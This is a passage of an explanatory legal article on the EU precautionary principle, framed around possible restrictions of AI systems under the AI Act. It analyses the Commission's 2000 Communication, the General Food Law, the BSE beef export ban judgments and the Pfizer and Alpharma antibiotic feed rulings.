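# The precautionary principle in EU case law and the halting of AI systems whose danger is not yet proven

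## The precautionary principle in EU law and how disputes about it reach the courts

The precautionary principle in European Union law allows authorities to protect against a risk before anyone has fully shown that the risk is real or how serious it is. The EU courts have accepted this, within limits, in disputes over British beef, antibiotics in animal feed, medicines and pesticides. The same issue now arises for artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act, a regulation of 2024, gives authorities powers to restrict AI systems or take them off the market, and they may well have to decide with incomplete evidence about a system's dangers.

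### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A bottle of bleach under a kitchen sink is a hazard because it can burn a child's throat. The risk is the probability that a child will drink from it, combined with how bad the injury would be. Locking the cupboard reduces the risk but not the hazard. If the label has come off and nobody remembers whether the bottle holds bleach or water, the household faces uncertainty, because the available information cannot show whether there is a risk or how large it is. Scientific uncertainty is the same situation faced by scientists or an expert committee. A parent who moves the bottle to a high shelf before finding out what is in it has taken a precautionary measure.

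The legal definitions are similar. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), known as the General Food Law, defines a hazard as an agent in food, or a condition of food, with the potential to harm health, and a risk as a function of the probability and severity of that harm. The Court of First Instance's judgment in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a case about an antibiotic in animal feed, ties risk more broadly to the probability that a product or procedure will damage "the interests safeguarded by the legal order". That wording is not limited to chemicals or germs, although human health was the only interest at stake in the case.

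### Experts assess, political authorities decide

EU law separates risk assessment from risk management. Scientists carry out the assessment in four steps, shown here with the bottle: they identify the hazard (is it bleach?), characterise it (how badly does a mouthful burn?), assess exposure (can the child open the cupboard?), and combine the answers into an estimate of how likely and how serious the harm is. The public authority is responsible for risk management, which means deciding how much risk to accept and what to do about it.

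The split exists because no measurement can show how much risk a society ought to bear. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the main policy document on the subject, treats that judgment as political. The General Food Law states that a scientific assessment may not supply everything a decision needs, and it allows authorities to weigh social, economic, ethical and environmental factors and the feasibility of controls. In Alpharma, the Court of First Instance likewise held that the institutions, advised by experts, set the threshold of probability and seriousness beyond which a risk is no longer acceptable, though they may not set it at zero risk.

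The precautionary principle is easily confused with the caution scientists use when they assess risks. Toxicologists, for example, extrapolate from animals to people, and when they set an acceptable daily intake they add a safety factor whose size depends on how uncertain the data are. The European Commission calls this a prudential approach and treats it as part of risk assessment. The precautionary principle applies during risk management, typically when the data are too poor for safety factors to work, for instance because scientists suspect a causal link but have not demonstrated it.

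In practice the two jobs are harder to keep apart than the scheme suggests. The Commission accepts that assessors may assume the worst case where data are inadequate, and it concedes that a series of such assumptions will exaggerate the real risk while guarding against an underestimate. A minister who receives such an assessment is deciding on a figure that already includes a good deal of caution. This is one reason the Commission wants scientists to report the remaining uncertainties, and the assumptions they used to fill the gaps, along with their conclusions.

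At the management stage, the authority may fund research, warn the public, issue a recommendation or impose a binding restriction. The Commission also considers a deliberate decision to do nothing a legitimate response.

### The Treaty

The principle came into EU law through environmental policy. *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies* (Ferri, 2025) traces the idea to the law and practice of some European states, particularly Germany, and its formal appearance to the Rio Declaration of 1992. In it, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The EU courts later turned this rule against delay into permission for the EU institutions to act despite uncertainty.

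The Maastricht Treaty, also of 1992, wrote the principle into Article 130r of the EC Treaty, the founding treaty of the European Community, which the EU has since absorbed. The article later became Article 174 and is now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It requires environmental policy to aim at a high level of protection and to be based on the precautionary principle, along with preventive action, the correction of damage at its source and the rule that the polluter pays. In preparing that policy, the EU must take account of the available scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of acting or failing to act. The article does not define the principle, and no other Treaty article mentions it.

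Beef and animal feed fall under farm policy, so the courts had to explain why a principle from environmental policy applied to them. The Court of Justice began to do so in its BSE judgments of 1998, and the Court of First Instance set out the full reasoning in Alpharma in 2002. Protecting human health is one of the objectives of environmental policy, and the Treaty obliges the institutions to build environmental requirements into their other policies. A separate article makes health protection part of every EU policy. The principle therefore covers measures that protect human health even when the institutions adopt them as farm policy. Later in 2002, in the Artegodan case on slimming drugs, the Court of First Instance called precaution a general principle of Community law.

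It is less settled whether the principle applies beyond health and the environment. The Commission's 2000 definition names only the environment and human, animal or plant health. *The precautionary principle*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal portal, adds consumer policy. Ferri still finds uncertainty about the principle's nature, definition, scope and enforceability, and regards the case law as the best guide to it. The judges' reasoning in Alpharma does not obviously extend to a product that might harm something other than health, such as privacy or fair treatment.

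### The Commission's Communication of 2000

In April 1999 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, urged the Commission to develop clear guidelines on the precautionary principle. The Commission responded in February 2000. It wanted to explain when it would rely on the principle and to stop governments from using it to disguise protectionism.

The European Commission set two preconditions for invoking the principle. Somebody must have identified potentially harmful effects of a phenomenon, product or procedure, and a scientific evaluation must have left the risk insufficiently certain because the data are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise. An authority that then decides to act has to satisfy six conditions:

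- The measure must be proportionate to the level of protection that the authority has chosen. A total ban may be excessive in one case and the only possible response in another.
- It must not discriminate. Comparable situations call for the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
- It must be consistent with what authorities have already done in similar areas where all the scientific data are available.
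- The authority must examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, with an economic analysis where that is feasible. The protection of health takes precedence over economic considerations.
- The measure must remain subject to review in the light of new scientific data.
- It must be capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence. For medicines, pesticides and food additives the law already places that burden on the producer, who needs approval before selling. For other products the Commission would shift the burden case by case and rejects any general rule.

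The first five conditions on this list apply to every risk-management measure, including those based on complete data. The Commission's point was that relying on precaution exempts nobody from them.

The Commission described its guidelines as general guidance that in no way modifies the Treaty or EU legislation. They are not law, but they do have some effect on the Commission itself. In Alpharma the Court of First Instance held that an institution may publish guidelines on how it will use its discretion, provided that they give directions on the approach to follow and do not depart from the Treaty. Judges will then check a contested measure against those guidelines, because equal treatment requires an institution to apply its announced approach to everyone. A company can therefore argue that the Commission ignored its own six conditions. The argument is weaker against a national authority,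 which never adopted the guidelines, and the company would have to show that the same requirement follows from the Treaty or from legislation.

### Article 7 of the General Food Law

Two years later, the European Parliament and Council defined the principle in binding legislation. They said a definition was necessary because governments had been invoking precaution to protect health, which had led to barriers to trade in food and feed, and the internal market needed a uniform basis for using the principle.

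Under Article 7, an authority first assesses the available information. If the assessment identifies a possibility of harmful effects on health, and scientific uncertainty persists, the authority may adopt provisional measures necessary for the EU's chosen high level of health protection while it waits for the information needed for a fuller risk assessment. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than that level of protection requires, taking technical and economic feasibility into account. The authority must review them within a reasonable period, which depends on the nature of the risk and the kind of information needed to resolve the uncertainty.

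Article 7's structure closely resembles a clause in the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which lets a country adopt provisional measures when evidence is insufficient, if it seeks better evidence and reviews the measures within a reasonable time. Article 7 binds both the EU institutions and national authorities, but only for food and feed. In other fields, a lawyer can cite it as the clearest statement of what precaution involves but must find the binding rule elsewhere.

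### Two courts and two routes

The two relevant EU courts are the General Court and the Court of Justice, both in Luxembourg. The General Court is the lower one, and the losing party can appeal its rulings to the Court of Justice on points of law. Until December 2009 the General Court was called the Court of First Instance, and its older rulings carry that name.

One way to reach them is an action for annulment, in which an applicant asks the EU courts to strike down an act of an EU institution. Member states may always bring one. A company may do so if the act is addressed to it, as an order naming that company would be. If the act is a general regulation, the company traditionally had to show that the regulation concerned it directly and individually, which is difficult, since a regulation by its nature applies to everyone in the trade. (Since 2009 the Treaty has dropped the requirement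 of individual concern for certain regulatory acts that need no implementing measures.)

The two antibiotics cases show how a company could meet that requirement. In December 1998 a Council regulation withdrew the authorisation of several antibiotics as feed additives. According to the commentary *Precautionary principle*, Pfizer was then the only producer of virginiamycin in the world, and Alpharma was the only manufacturer and largest supplier of bacitracin zinc in the European Economic Area. The Court of First Instance admitted Alpharma's action because the regulation had ended, or at least suspended, a procedure for a new authorisation in which the applicant had procedural guarantees. This, rather than its market position, distinguished Alpharma from everyone else.

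The other way to reach the EU courts is through a national court. A national judge who doubts what an EU rule means or whether it is valid may refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Court answers it, and the national judge then decides the case. This is the usual path for disputes over a national authority's order, because companies challenge such orders in that country's courts. It is also open to people who could not have sued directly in the EU courts. *Fact or fiction* (2020) describes how the Criminal Court of Foix, in France, asked whether the EU's pesticides regulation was compatible with the precautionary principle. The prosecution had accepted the request because the regulation's legality might affect the legal basis of its case against the defendants.

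Pfizer and Alpharma had complained of too much precaution, whereas the French court in Foix asked whether a law contained too little. The BSE litigation used both routes: the British government sued for annulment, while an English court referred a question from a case that farmers had brought. On either route, the judges look mainly for obvious mistakes and let the authority choose what level of risk is acceptable.

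### Some law must already grant the power

An authority cannot halt a product by citing the precautionary principle alone. The principle guides how an authority uses its powers, but those powers must come from a specific law. In Alpharma the Court of First Instance derived this from legal certainty, the requirement that people be able to foresee what the law demands of them. Any act with binding effects must take its force from a provision of EU law and indicate that provision as its legal basis. An act that omits the article number can still be valid if other parts of it make the basis clear, but not if the omission leaves the parties and the court uncertain. For the antibiotics, the rules came from a 1970 directive on feed additives, which already recognised "serious reasons concerning human health" as grounds for reserving a substance for medical use.

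The General Food Law similarly separates the precautionary principle from the power to act, but within a single text. Under Article 7, provisional measures "may be adopted". Article 4 suggests that this phrase does not create a free-standing power, since it describes Articles 5 to 10 as a general framework to follow when authorities take measures. The Commission's emergency power is in Article 53, where the European Parliament and Council set separate conditions. It must be evident that a food or feed is likely to pose a serious risk to the environment or to the health of people or animals, and the member states concerned must be unable to contain that risk well enough with their own measures.

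Those conditions are stricter than the "possibility of harmful effects" in Article 7. The Commission can use the precautionary principle to argue that incomplete data are enough to make a serious risk likely, but not to satisfy the second condition, which concerns what the member states are able to do and must be met however uncertain the science is.

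## The BSE rulings: how new information opened an emergency power

Before the General Food Law, the Commission's emergency power over beef came from two directives on veterinary checks, 89/662 and 90/425. Each contained a safeguard clause, which allowed emergency restrictions on products that could otherwise circulate freely. If a disease or other cause was likely to be a serious hazard to animals or to human health, the Commission had to adopt "the necessary measures". In March 1996 it used both clauses against bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which vets had identified in Britain ten years earlier. Much of the litigation was about whether a disease that was already well known could still justify emergency action.

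### From the British announcement to the export ban

BSE is a disease that destroys the brains of cattle. They probably caught it from feed containing the remains of infected animals. It incubates for several years, and in 1996 nobody could detect it in a live animal during incubation. Britain had banned ruminant protein from cattle and sheep feed in July 1988. In November 1989 it had also banned selling the offal most likely to carry the infection, such as brain and spinal cord, for human food. The Commission had also restricted exports, most recently in 1994 and 1995.

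On 20 March 1996 the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), an independent scientific body advising the British government, reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in people under 42. CJD is a fatal brain disease that generally affects older people. SEAC had no direct evidence of a link with BSE. In the absence of any credible alternative, however, it considered exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban "the most likely explanation". It called for strict enforcement of the existing controls, the deboning of carcasses from cattle over 30 months old, and an end to mammalian meat and bone meal in feed for all farm animals. With those steps, it concluded, the risk from eating beef was likely to be extremely small, as Tesauro recounts in *Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro* (1997). (An Advocate General gives the Court of Justice independent advice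 before it rules, and the judges need not follow it.)

Several member states and non-EU countries closed their markets to British beef almost at once. On 22 March the EU's Scientific Veterinary Committee concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passed to humans. But it had always considered transmission possible, and it recommended extending the British deboning rule to trade between member states, acting against meat and bone meal in feed, and continuing research. It did not recommend an export ban. One committee member attached a warning that the data on muscle meat came from only nine cattle and could not establish that the meat was safe.

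SEAC repeated its advice on 24 March and stressed that it could not confirm a causal link. It also could not quantify the risk. Nobody knew how easily the infection crossed from cattle to people, how much of it the various tissues contained, or whether a small enough dose was harmless.

Three days later the Commission banned the United Kingdom from exporting live cattle, their semen and embryos, beef, and products from slaughtered cattle that might enter food, feed, medicines or cosmetics. The ban applied worldwide and also covered mammalian meat and bone meal. In the preamble to its *Commission Decision of 27 March 1996* (Decision 96/239), the Commission wrote that no definitive position on transmission to humans was possible and that "a risk of transmission cannot be excluded". It described the ban as a temporary emergency measure but set no end date. It promised an inspection, detailed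 scientific study and a review, and required the United Kingdom to report on its controls every two weeks.

The National Farmers' Union and nine businesses challenged the British measures that enforced the ban. Their case and the British government's own action both reached the Court of Justice in May 1996. In July 1996 the Court refused to suspend the ban, and on 5 May 1998 it upheld the ban in both cases. The farmers' case is *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (C-157/96), which lawyers usually call *National Farmers' Union*. The government's is *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v Commission* (C-180/96). The two judgments are almost identical on the main issues.

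### Why a ten-year-old disease could trigger emergency powers

The British government argued that there had been no "outbreak" of the kind the directives required. BSE had existed for years, and both Britain and the Commission had already designed their controls on the assumption that it might infect people. In its view, SEAC had identified a threat that the authorities had already considered.

The European Court of Justice relied on the purpose of the safeguard clauses, which was to let the Commission intervene quickly against a threat to health. That purpose would fail if the Commission could not react when new information significantly changed what scientists knew about an existing disease, particularly how it spreads or what it does. SEAC had supplied such information. The link between BSE and CJD, the Court held, "had ceased to be a theoretical hypothesis and had become a possibility".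 The cattle were no more infectious on 21 March than on 19 March, but the authorities had much better reason to think that people could catch the disease. Tesauro had likewise advised that the directives did not require a disease to have broken out for the first time, and that a change in the scientific information about it was itself a new factor.

SEAC had linked the ten cases to exposure before the 1989 offal ban, so its announcement could be read as bad news about beef that people had eaten years earlier. The Commission replied that nothing suggested the cases dated from that period, which is hard to reconcile with SEAC's statement. Its argument about the controls was stronger. It submitted that the feed ban had taken a long time to work, that the offal ban had been ineffective, and that more than 11,000 cases of BSE had never been traced to their herd of origin. The judges did not repeat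 that figure, but they relied on "uncertainty as to the adequacy and effectiveness" of the earlier measures when they upheld the Commission's choice of a ban. If Britain could have shown that its controls worked, SEAC's dating of the infections would have been a much stronger argument against the ban.

The judgments do not settle how strong the new information has to be. The Court called the link a "possibility" in one paragraph and a "probable link" nine paragraphs later. SEAC's advice was also more than speculation, since it had ten patients and no other credible explanation for their illness. A lawyer who cites these cases to argue that any conceivable danger is enough will have to account for those facts and the directives' requirement that a serious hazard be likely.

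Once the clauses applied, they gave the Commission wide powers. The directives set no limit on how long "the necessary measures" could last or the territory they could cover. They allowed authorities to quarantine or destroy suspect consignments, and from this the Court inferred that confining animals and products to one territory was an appropriate response to a serious hazard. Britain objected that containment suits a contagious, airborne disease such as foot-and-mouth, whereas cattle caught BSE from feed. The Court did not answer that objection directly. It checked only whether the Commission had clearly exceeded its discretion, and found that it had not.

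### The recital about worried consumers

The Commission had also written in the preamble that uncertainty about BSE had "created serious concern among consumers". The farmers and the British government took this to show that the ban's real purpose was to reassure consumers and rescue the beef market in the rest of Europe. The directives allowed emergency measures to protect health, and the British government argued that economic reasons were not enough.

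In EU law an institution misuses its powers if it acts solely or mainly to achieve a purpose other than the one it has stated, or to evade a procedure that the Treaty prescribes. This is difficult to prove. The European Court of Justice read the preamble as a whole rather than considering the phrase about consumers in isolation. The Commission had referred to the risk of transmission, examined the new British measures and consulted two veterinary committees, all of which pointed to health as its main concern. An authority may therefore hope that a ban will also restore public confidence, provided that this is not its main aim. The result might have been different if the Commission had written only about consumers or had not consulted any scientists.

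The British government also complained that the Commission had not explained why the existing controls were inadequate. The Court accepted a brief explanation because the matter was urgent and Britain knew the background well. Britain had just tightened its own controls in response to SEAC, and the Commission could cite that as a reason for doing more.

### What paragraph 63 does

In the best-known sentence of the judgments, the Court held that when it is uncertain whether risks to human health exist or how large they are, the institutions may act to protect people before the "reality and seriousness" of the danger is completely clear. The sentence appears in paragraph 63 of National Farmers' Union and paragraph 99 of the British government's case.

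Later courts and lawyers treat this as an early statement of the precautionary principle, but the European Court of Justice did not use that name in either judgment. In the next paragraph, it cited the Treaty article on environmental policy for its high level of protection and its principle of preventive action, but omitted the article's reference to precaution.

Before paragraph 63, the Court had already found that the directives gave the Commission the power to act and that SEAC's information had met their conditions. In paragraph 63 it was considering proportionality, in particular the complaint that the ban was unnecessary because nobody had shown that the existing controls left people in danger. The Court answered that an authority may treat a measure as necessary while the danger is still unproven. That reasoning does not create a power to act or make every measure proportionate.

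The Court next considered the words "emergency measure" and "temporarily" in the Commission's preamble, and the promise of a review. The ban did apply for an unlimited period, as the farmers had objected, but the judges found it enough that the Commission had tied it to future scientific work. A ban justified by uncertainty becomes harder to justify as evidence comes in, so the authority must be prepared to review it. The Court returned to the ban's temporary nature when it considered the less restrictive alternatives that Britain had proposed. Without comparing each alternative with the ban, it held that, given the seriousness of the risk and the urgency, a general ban was not manifestly inappropriate "on a temporary basis" while scientists produced more detailed information.

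### Proportionality, product by product

Britain and the farmers also argued that, even if some ban was justified, it should not have covered every product, so the Court considered the products separately.

Earlier restrictions had already stopped the export of most live cattle, so the only live cattle newly affected by the ban were calves under six months old whose mothers were not known or suspected to have BSE. Britain pointed out that these calves had never eaten meat and bone meal, but scientists did not know whether a cow could pass BSE to her calf. Britain also had no system for tagging cattle and controlling their movements, so nobody could be certain that a particular mother was healthy.

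Because BSE has a long incubation period, authorities had to treat all cattle aged six months or more as potentially infected, even if they looked well. Meat always contains some nervous and lymphatic tissue, and the committee member's warning about the nine cattle meant that muscle itself was also suspect. Britain cited independent research that had found no detectable infectivity in muscle, even from sick animals. But the Court also had evidence that the controls were failing. Inspectors had begun unannounced visits only in May 1995 and had found that a significant proportion of slaughterhouses were breaking the rules. The farmers proposed certifying beef from BSE-free herds, but Tesauro noted that Britain had kept records only of infected and suspect animals, so a certificate could not reliably show where a cow had been or what it had eaten.

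The Court addressed semen and embryos in one sentence, noting that nobody had definitively excluded transmission from parent to offspring. Britain said the EU's veterinary committee had already cleared semen. The Commission answered that it had no recent opinion on the subject and that research was still in progress.

The judges held that the Commission had shown "appropriate caution" by banning tallow and gelatin until it had completed its overall examination. They identified no specific gap in knowledge about either product. This justification is the weakest in the judgments, and it depends heavily on the ban being temporary.

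**Exports outside the EU.** The ban covered these exports to make the rest of it work. Beef sent to a non-EU country might return to the EU in another form, and import controls could not wholly prevent that. The Commission added that these exports made up no more than about 5% of British beef production, so including them added relatively little to the ban's burden. The Court did not adopt that estimate.

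The Commission wanted the judges to weigh the ban together with a support package of about ECU 2.5 billion (the ecu was the euro's forerunner), which included income support for farmers and research funding. The Court recorded the argument but did not use it in its reasoning. A ban that ruined an industry without compensation might have raised a harder question, which the judges did not have to answer.

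The Court quickly rejected the remaining pleas. Britain claimed discrimination, because other member states also had BSE but faced no ban. The Commission replied that 99.7% of confirmed cases had occurred in the United Kingdom, while Tesauro put the share of European cases at 97.9%. The Court used neither figure. It held that the situations were not comparable, because nobody had ever denied that almost all the cases were British. It also rejected the arguments that the ban conflicted with the aims of farm policy, that the list of products was unclear, and that the directives lacked a proper legal basis.

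### Review in practice

The European Commission relaxed the ban within three months. After taking advice from several scientific committees, it allowed exports of semen, and of gelatin and tallow under the conditions in its *Commission Decision of 11 June 1996 amending Decision 96/239/EC* (1996). Gelatin made from bone, for example, had to be treated with acid and alkali and then heated to about 140 °C, and Commission inspectors had to visit Britain before shipments could resume. The original justification for the ban had been weakest for these three products. Even so, Tesauro advised that lifting a ban later does not show that it was unnecessary at the start, because the test is what the authority knew when it acted.

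Britain had less success when it tried to challenge the pace of the review. It asked the European Court of Justice to annul three statements from April and May 1996 in which the Commission had indicated that all or most of the ban would stay. The Court refused because the statements were declarations of intent with no legal effect. The Commission suggested that Britain could instead bring an action for failure to act if it thought the facts now obliged the Commission to act.

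By the time of the judgments, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 16 March 1998* (1998) had replaced Decision 96/239 and continued most of the restrictions. From that year, Northern Ireland could export beef under a certified-herds scheme, similar to an approach the farmers had proposed in 1996. A scheme based on the animals' dates of birth followed in 1999. According to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 657/2006* (2006), the ban could be fully lifted only if there were fewer than 200 BSE cases per million adult cattle and British controls passed an inspection. The ban ended on 3 May 2006, as Agence Europe reported in *Ban on British beef lifted* (2006). The "temporary" restrictions had lasted ten years, and cattle born before August 1996 still could not be exported.

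### The human toll and the case for acting earlier

By February 2025 variant CJD had killed 178 people in the United Kingdom, and no known patient was still alive, according to the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025). Doctors had confirmed 123 of the cases and classed the other 55 as probable. The link between BSE and variant CJD, which SEAC could not confirm in March 1996, proved to be real. Studies in 1996 and 1997 found that the features of the two diseases matched and differed from those of scrapie, the related disease in sheep, and of ordinary CJD.

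The size of the danger remained uncertain for much longer. In *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, a case study for the European Environment Agency written some years after the ban, van Zwanenberg and Millstone still reported that there might be no more than another 100 cases or as many as a million. The actual toll is close to the bottom of that range. Waiting for a reliable estimate would have delayed action by many years.

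The 1996 export ban looks justified in hindsight, but the most important opportunities seem to have passed by then. If SEAC was right about when the first patients caught the disease, no export ban in 1996 could have saved them. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone found that British officials recognised a possible risk to humans as soon as vets diagnosed BSE in 1986. The agriculture ministry at first kept the information to itself, partly because it feared for exports, and sick cattle continued to enter the food supply until 1988. Compensating farmers for the roughly 1,200 visibly sick animals recorded in 1987 and early 1988 would have cost about £1.5 million. By 1998 the government expected to spend £4.2 billion on BSE between 1996 and 2001. The comparison is not entirely fair, because removing the sick animals would have left many infected but healthy-looking ones in the food chain, but it shows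 how cheap some early precautions were.

The official British inquiry under Lord Phillips was more forgiving, concluding in 2000 that the government had been anxious to protect human health and had made appropriate decisions, though it did not always make them in time or enforce them properly. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find this conclusion hard to reconcile with the evidence the inquiry itself collected.

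The EU was also slow to act. Britain banned suspect protein from its own cattle feed in 1988 but kept exporting it, and its sales of meat and bone meal to the rest of the EU roughly doubled the following year, to about 25,000 tonnes. The Commission asked Britain to stop in 1989, Britain refused, and an EU-wide ban on feeding such meal to ruminants came only in 1994. From 1990, scientists found that domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, could catch BSE from food. That finding significantly altered what was known about how the disease spread, which is the test the Court later applied to SEAC's announcement. The Commission could arguably have used its safeguard clauses years earlier, although it would still have had to show, without any known human case, that a serious hazard was likely.

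## The Pfizer and Alpharma rulings: how much science must stand behind a ban

The BSE judgments left open how little evidence could support a ban. The Court of First Instance faced that question in 2002, in two cases about antibiotics in animal feed. Nobody had proved that this use harmed people, and in the Pfizer case the EU's own scientific committee saw no immediate danger.

### Growth promoters and resistant bacteria

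Farmers had long mixed very small doses of antibiotics into the feed of poultry, pigs and calves to bring the animals to slaughter weight faster and on less feed. One of these growth promoters, virginiamycin, had been on the market for more than thirty years and had no other use, according to the Court of First Instance's judgment in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002).

Bacteria that develop resistance to one antibiotic may also resist others of the same family (cross-resistance). Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramin family, which also includes two human medicines. French doctors had prescribed one of them, pristinamycin, for thirty years. The other, Synercid, was new, and the United States had approved it but the EU had not yet done so.

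Doctors used neither drug very often, but they expected to need them more. The bacteria *Enterococcus faecium* and *Staphylococcus aureus* cause dangerous infections in hospital patients with weak immune systems. The main treatment was vancomycin, an antibiotic from a different family, but resistance to it was growing, so Synercid might become the last resort. The fear was that virginiamycin would breed resistant bacteria in pigs and chickens, that the bacteria or their resistance genes would reach people, and that Synercid would then fail in patients who had no other option.

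Specialists broadly agreed that excessive and inappropriate use of antibiotics in human medicine was the main cause of resistance in people. Many also accepted that growth promoters played some part. Specialists disagreed about whether resistance passed from animals to people, how likely that was and how much it mattered. Both sides in the Pfizer case accepted that nobody had scientifically proved either the transfer or the resulting resistance in humans for the streptogramins.

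### Denmark's ban and the scientific committee's advice

Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed from 16 January 1998. It relied on a safeguard clause in the 1970 directive on feed additives, which let a member state suspend an authorised additive on its own territory if new information, or a reassessment of existing information, showed a danger to health. Denmark then had to justify the ban to the other member states. In February 1998 an Irish minister told the Irish parliament that Ireland would support the Danish position if the evidence established a risk.

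Denmark's case came from scientists at its State Veterinary Laboratory. They conceded that there was no serious risk to public health yet, because Danish doctors did not prescribe streptogramins. But they wrote that doctors might start to do so, and that the use of virginiamycin in feed would then increase the risk of harmful resistance.

When Sweden joined the EU, it secured the right to keep its own restrictions on antibiotics in feed until the end of 1998. The EU had to decide by that deadline on Sweden's request to change the common rules.

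Pfizer replied that the Danish studies were preliminary and methodologically flawed. It argued that the data did not allow a detailed assessment of any potential risk, and that new information about bacteria taken from human patients contradicted the theory behind the ban.

The Commission consulted its independent advisers on feed, the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), which delivered its opinion on 10 July 1998. SCAN found no new evidence that streptogramin resistance passed from animal bacteria to bacteria in the human gut. It considered resistance in *E. faecium* and *S. aureus* a legitimate worry but did not think the Danish data justified urgent action. Danish monitoring had found no cases of vancomycin-resistant *E. faecium*, and Denmark had one of the lowest rates of methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) in Europe and North America, so its doctors had no clinical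 reason to start using streptogramins soon. SCAN concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark.

SCAN's advice on the longer term was more mixed. The committee shared the general concern about a reservoir of resistance genes in farm animals. It thought a full assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance moved from livestock to people, and would have to cover all medical and agricultural uses of antibiotics. But it was firmly convinced that no danger from virginiamycin would materialise before scientists had finished that work, and very probably not for some years afterwards. In the meantime, it believed, monitoring would detect any significant rise in resistance.

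A week later Denmark told the other member states' representatives about a new experiment on live rats, and in October it asked the Commission and SCAN to reassess the question in light of it. In November SCAN recorded in its minutes that the study added no new information, without explaining why.

On 17 December 1998 the Council withdrew the authorisation of the antibiotics virginiamycin, bacitracin zinc, spiramycin and tylosin phosphate. Four others stayed on the market, according to the Court's press release, which Times Higher Education published as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The Council presented the ban as a provisional precaution and told the Commission to re-examine it before the end of 2000 in light of further research and monitoring.

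Pfizer and Alpharma sued, accusing the institutions of trying to eliminate every risk and of putting political convenience before science. Denmark, Sweden and Finland supported the Council in the Pfizer case, as did the United Kingdom, which had challenged the beef ban a few years earlier.

### The test, from suspicion to ban

In June 1999 the President of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the ban while the cases were pending, as *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) records. On 11 September 2002 the Court dismissed both actions. The two judgments give almost the same account of the precautionary principle.

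The Court of First Instance started from the BSE judgments, which allow authorities to act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. It reasoned that because the precautionary principle applies only where the science is unsettled, a risk assessment cannot be required to provide "conclusive scientific evidence" of the risk or of how serious the harm would be. Authorities also do not have to wait until someone has been harmed, since waiting would defeat the purpose of a principle meant to prevent harm.

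An authority may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, which the Court described as "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The risk must appear "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time". A ban can therefore rest on evidence that falls well short of proof, but not merely on an account of how harm might occur.

The Court judges the authority by the facts that were available, or should have been, at the time of the ban. The authority does not lose merely because later research is reassuring, but it cannot defend the ban by saying that it overlooked a study that already existed.

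The Court rejected zero risk as a standard because nobody can prove scientifically that adding an antibiotic to feed carries no present or future risk. If an authority could demand such proof, it could ban any additive, and the requirement of scientific support would be meaningless. The Court found a hypothetical approach to risk even less appropriate where the law already requires approval before a product is sold, since prior approval is itself a way of applying the precautionary principle. This point about prior approval carries less weight for products that can be sold without it, but that does not mean conjecture would be enough to ban them.

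**The acceptable level of risk.** Within those limits, the authority decides how probable and how serious a harm must be before society should no longer accept it. The Court listed factors that may influence the choice:

- how severe the effect on health would be, and how far it would extend
- whether the effect would persist or could be reversed
- whether it might appear only after a delay
- how concrete the risk looks in the light of existing knowledge

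An authority can use these factors to justify acting on a fairly small chance of grave and permanent harm while tolerating a larger chance of mild harm. It must aim for a high level of protection, but not necessarily the highest technically possible. The Court did not express the threshold as a figure, so an authority can apply the rule even when nobody can calculate the probability. Without a figure, however, a company will find it hard to show that the authority set the threshold to fit a decision it had already taken.

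Experts must assess the risk before the authority acts, and their advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. The authority does not have to wait for a full assessment, which may take years of research, and it may act at very short notice if the level of risk seems unacceptable. It must still obtain as thorough an assessment as the circumstances allow, with information "sufficiently reliable and cogent" for it to understand the scientific question and decide in full knowledge of the facts.

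Whether a risk is supported or conjectural is therefore a matter of judgment. The rulings require only some probability of harm, backed by scientific data. The phrase "real risk" in the Court's press release does not quite capture this standard, because it could suggest that the risk must first be proven.

### What the studies showed and left open

The evidence against virginiamycin was much stronger for the early steps in the feared chain of events than for the later ones. The Danish laboratory reported many indications that feeding the drug to pigs and broiler chickens helped resistant *E. faecium* survive. These bacteria also resisted pristinamycin and Synercid, so the danger extended to medicines that doctors used.

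The laboratory's evidence that resistance could reach people was less direct. It had found *satA*, a gene that makes bacteria resistant to streptogramins, in some resistant *E. faecium* from animals. The same gene had turned up in bacteria that infected hospital patients in France. The Danish scientists thought it very likely that the resistant bacteria could pass from animals to humans, and could not rule out that the gene would then move into the bacteria people normally carry.

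The same gene would be expected in both places if resistance had spread from farms to hospitals, but its presence in both does not show which way it spread. French doctors had been prescribing pristinamycin for three decades, which could have encouraged resistance among their patients without any contribution from livestock.

The rat experiment, by B. Jacobsen and colleagues, examined a different step, the transfer of *satA* between strains of *E. faecium* inside the gut of a living mammal. Denmark presented it as evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people under natural conditions. That was a generous interpretation, because the strains were isogenic (genetically almost identical) and the host was a laboratory rat. Such an experiment can make the mechanism more believable, but it cannot establish whether the gene moves from a pig's bacteria to a person's, or how often.

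No study had shown a streptogramin failing in a patient because of virginiamycin in feed. SCAN observed that in France, where farmers used virginiamycin and doctors used pristinamycin, virginiamycin had not affected the use of pristinamycin. This was probably Pfizer's best evidence, since harm should have been easiest to find in France.

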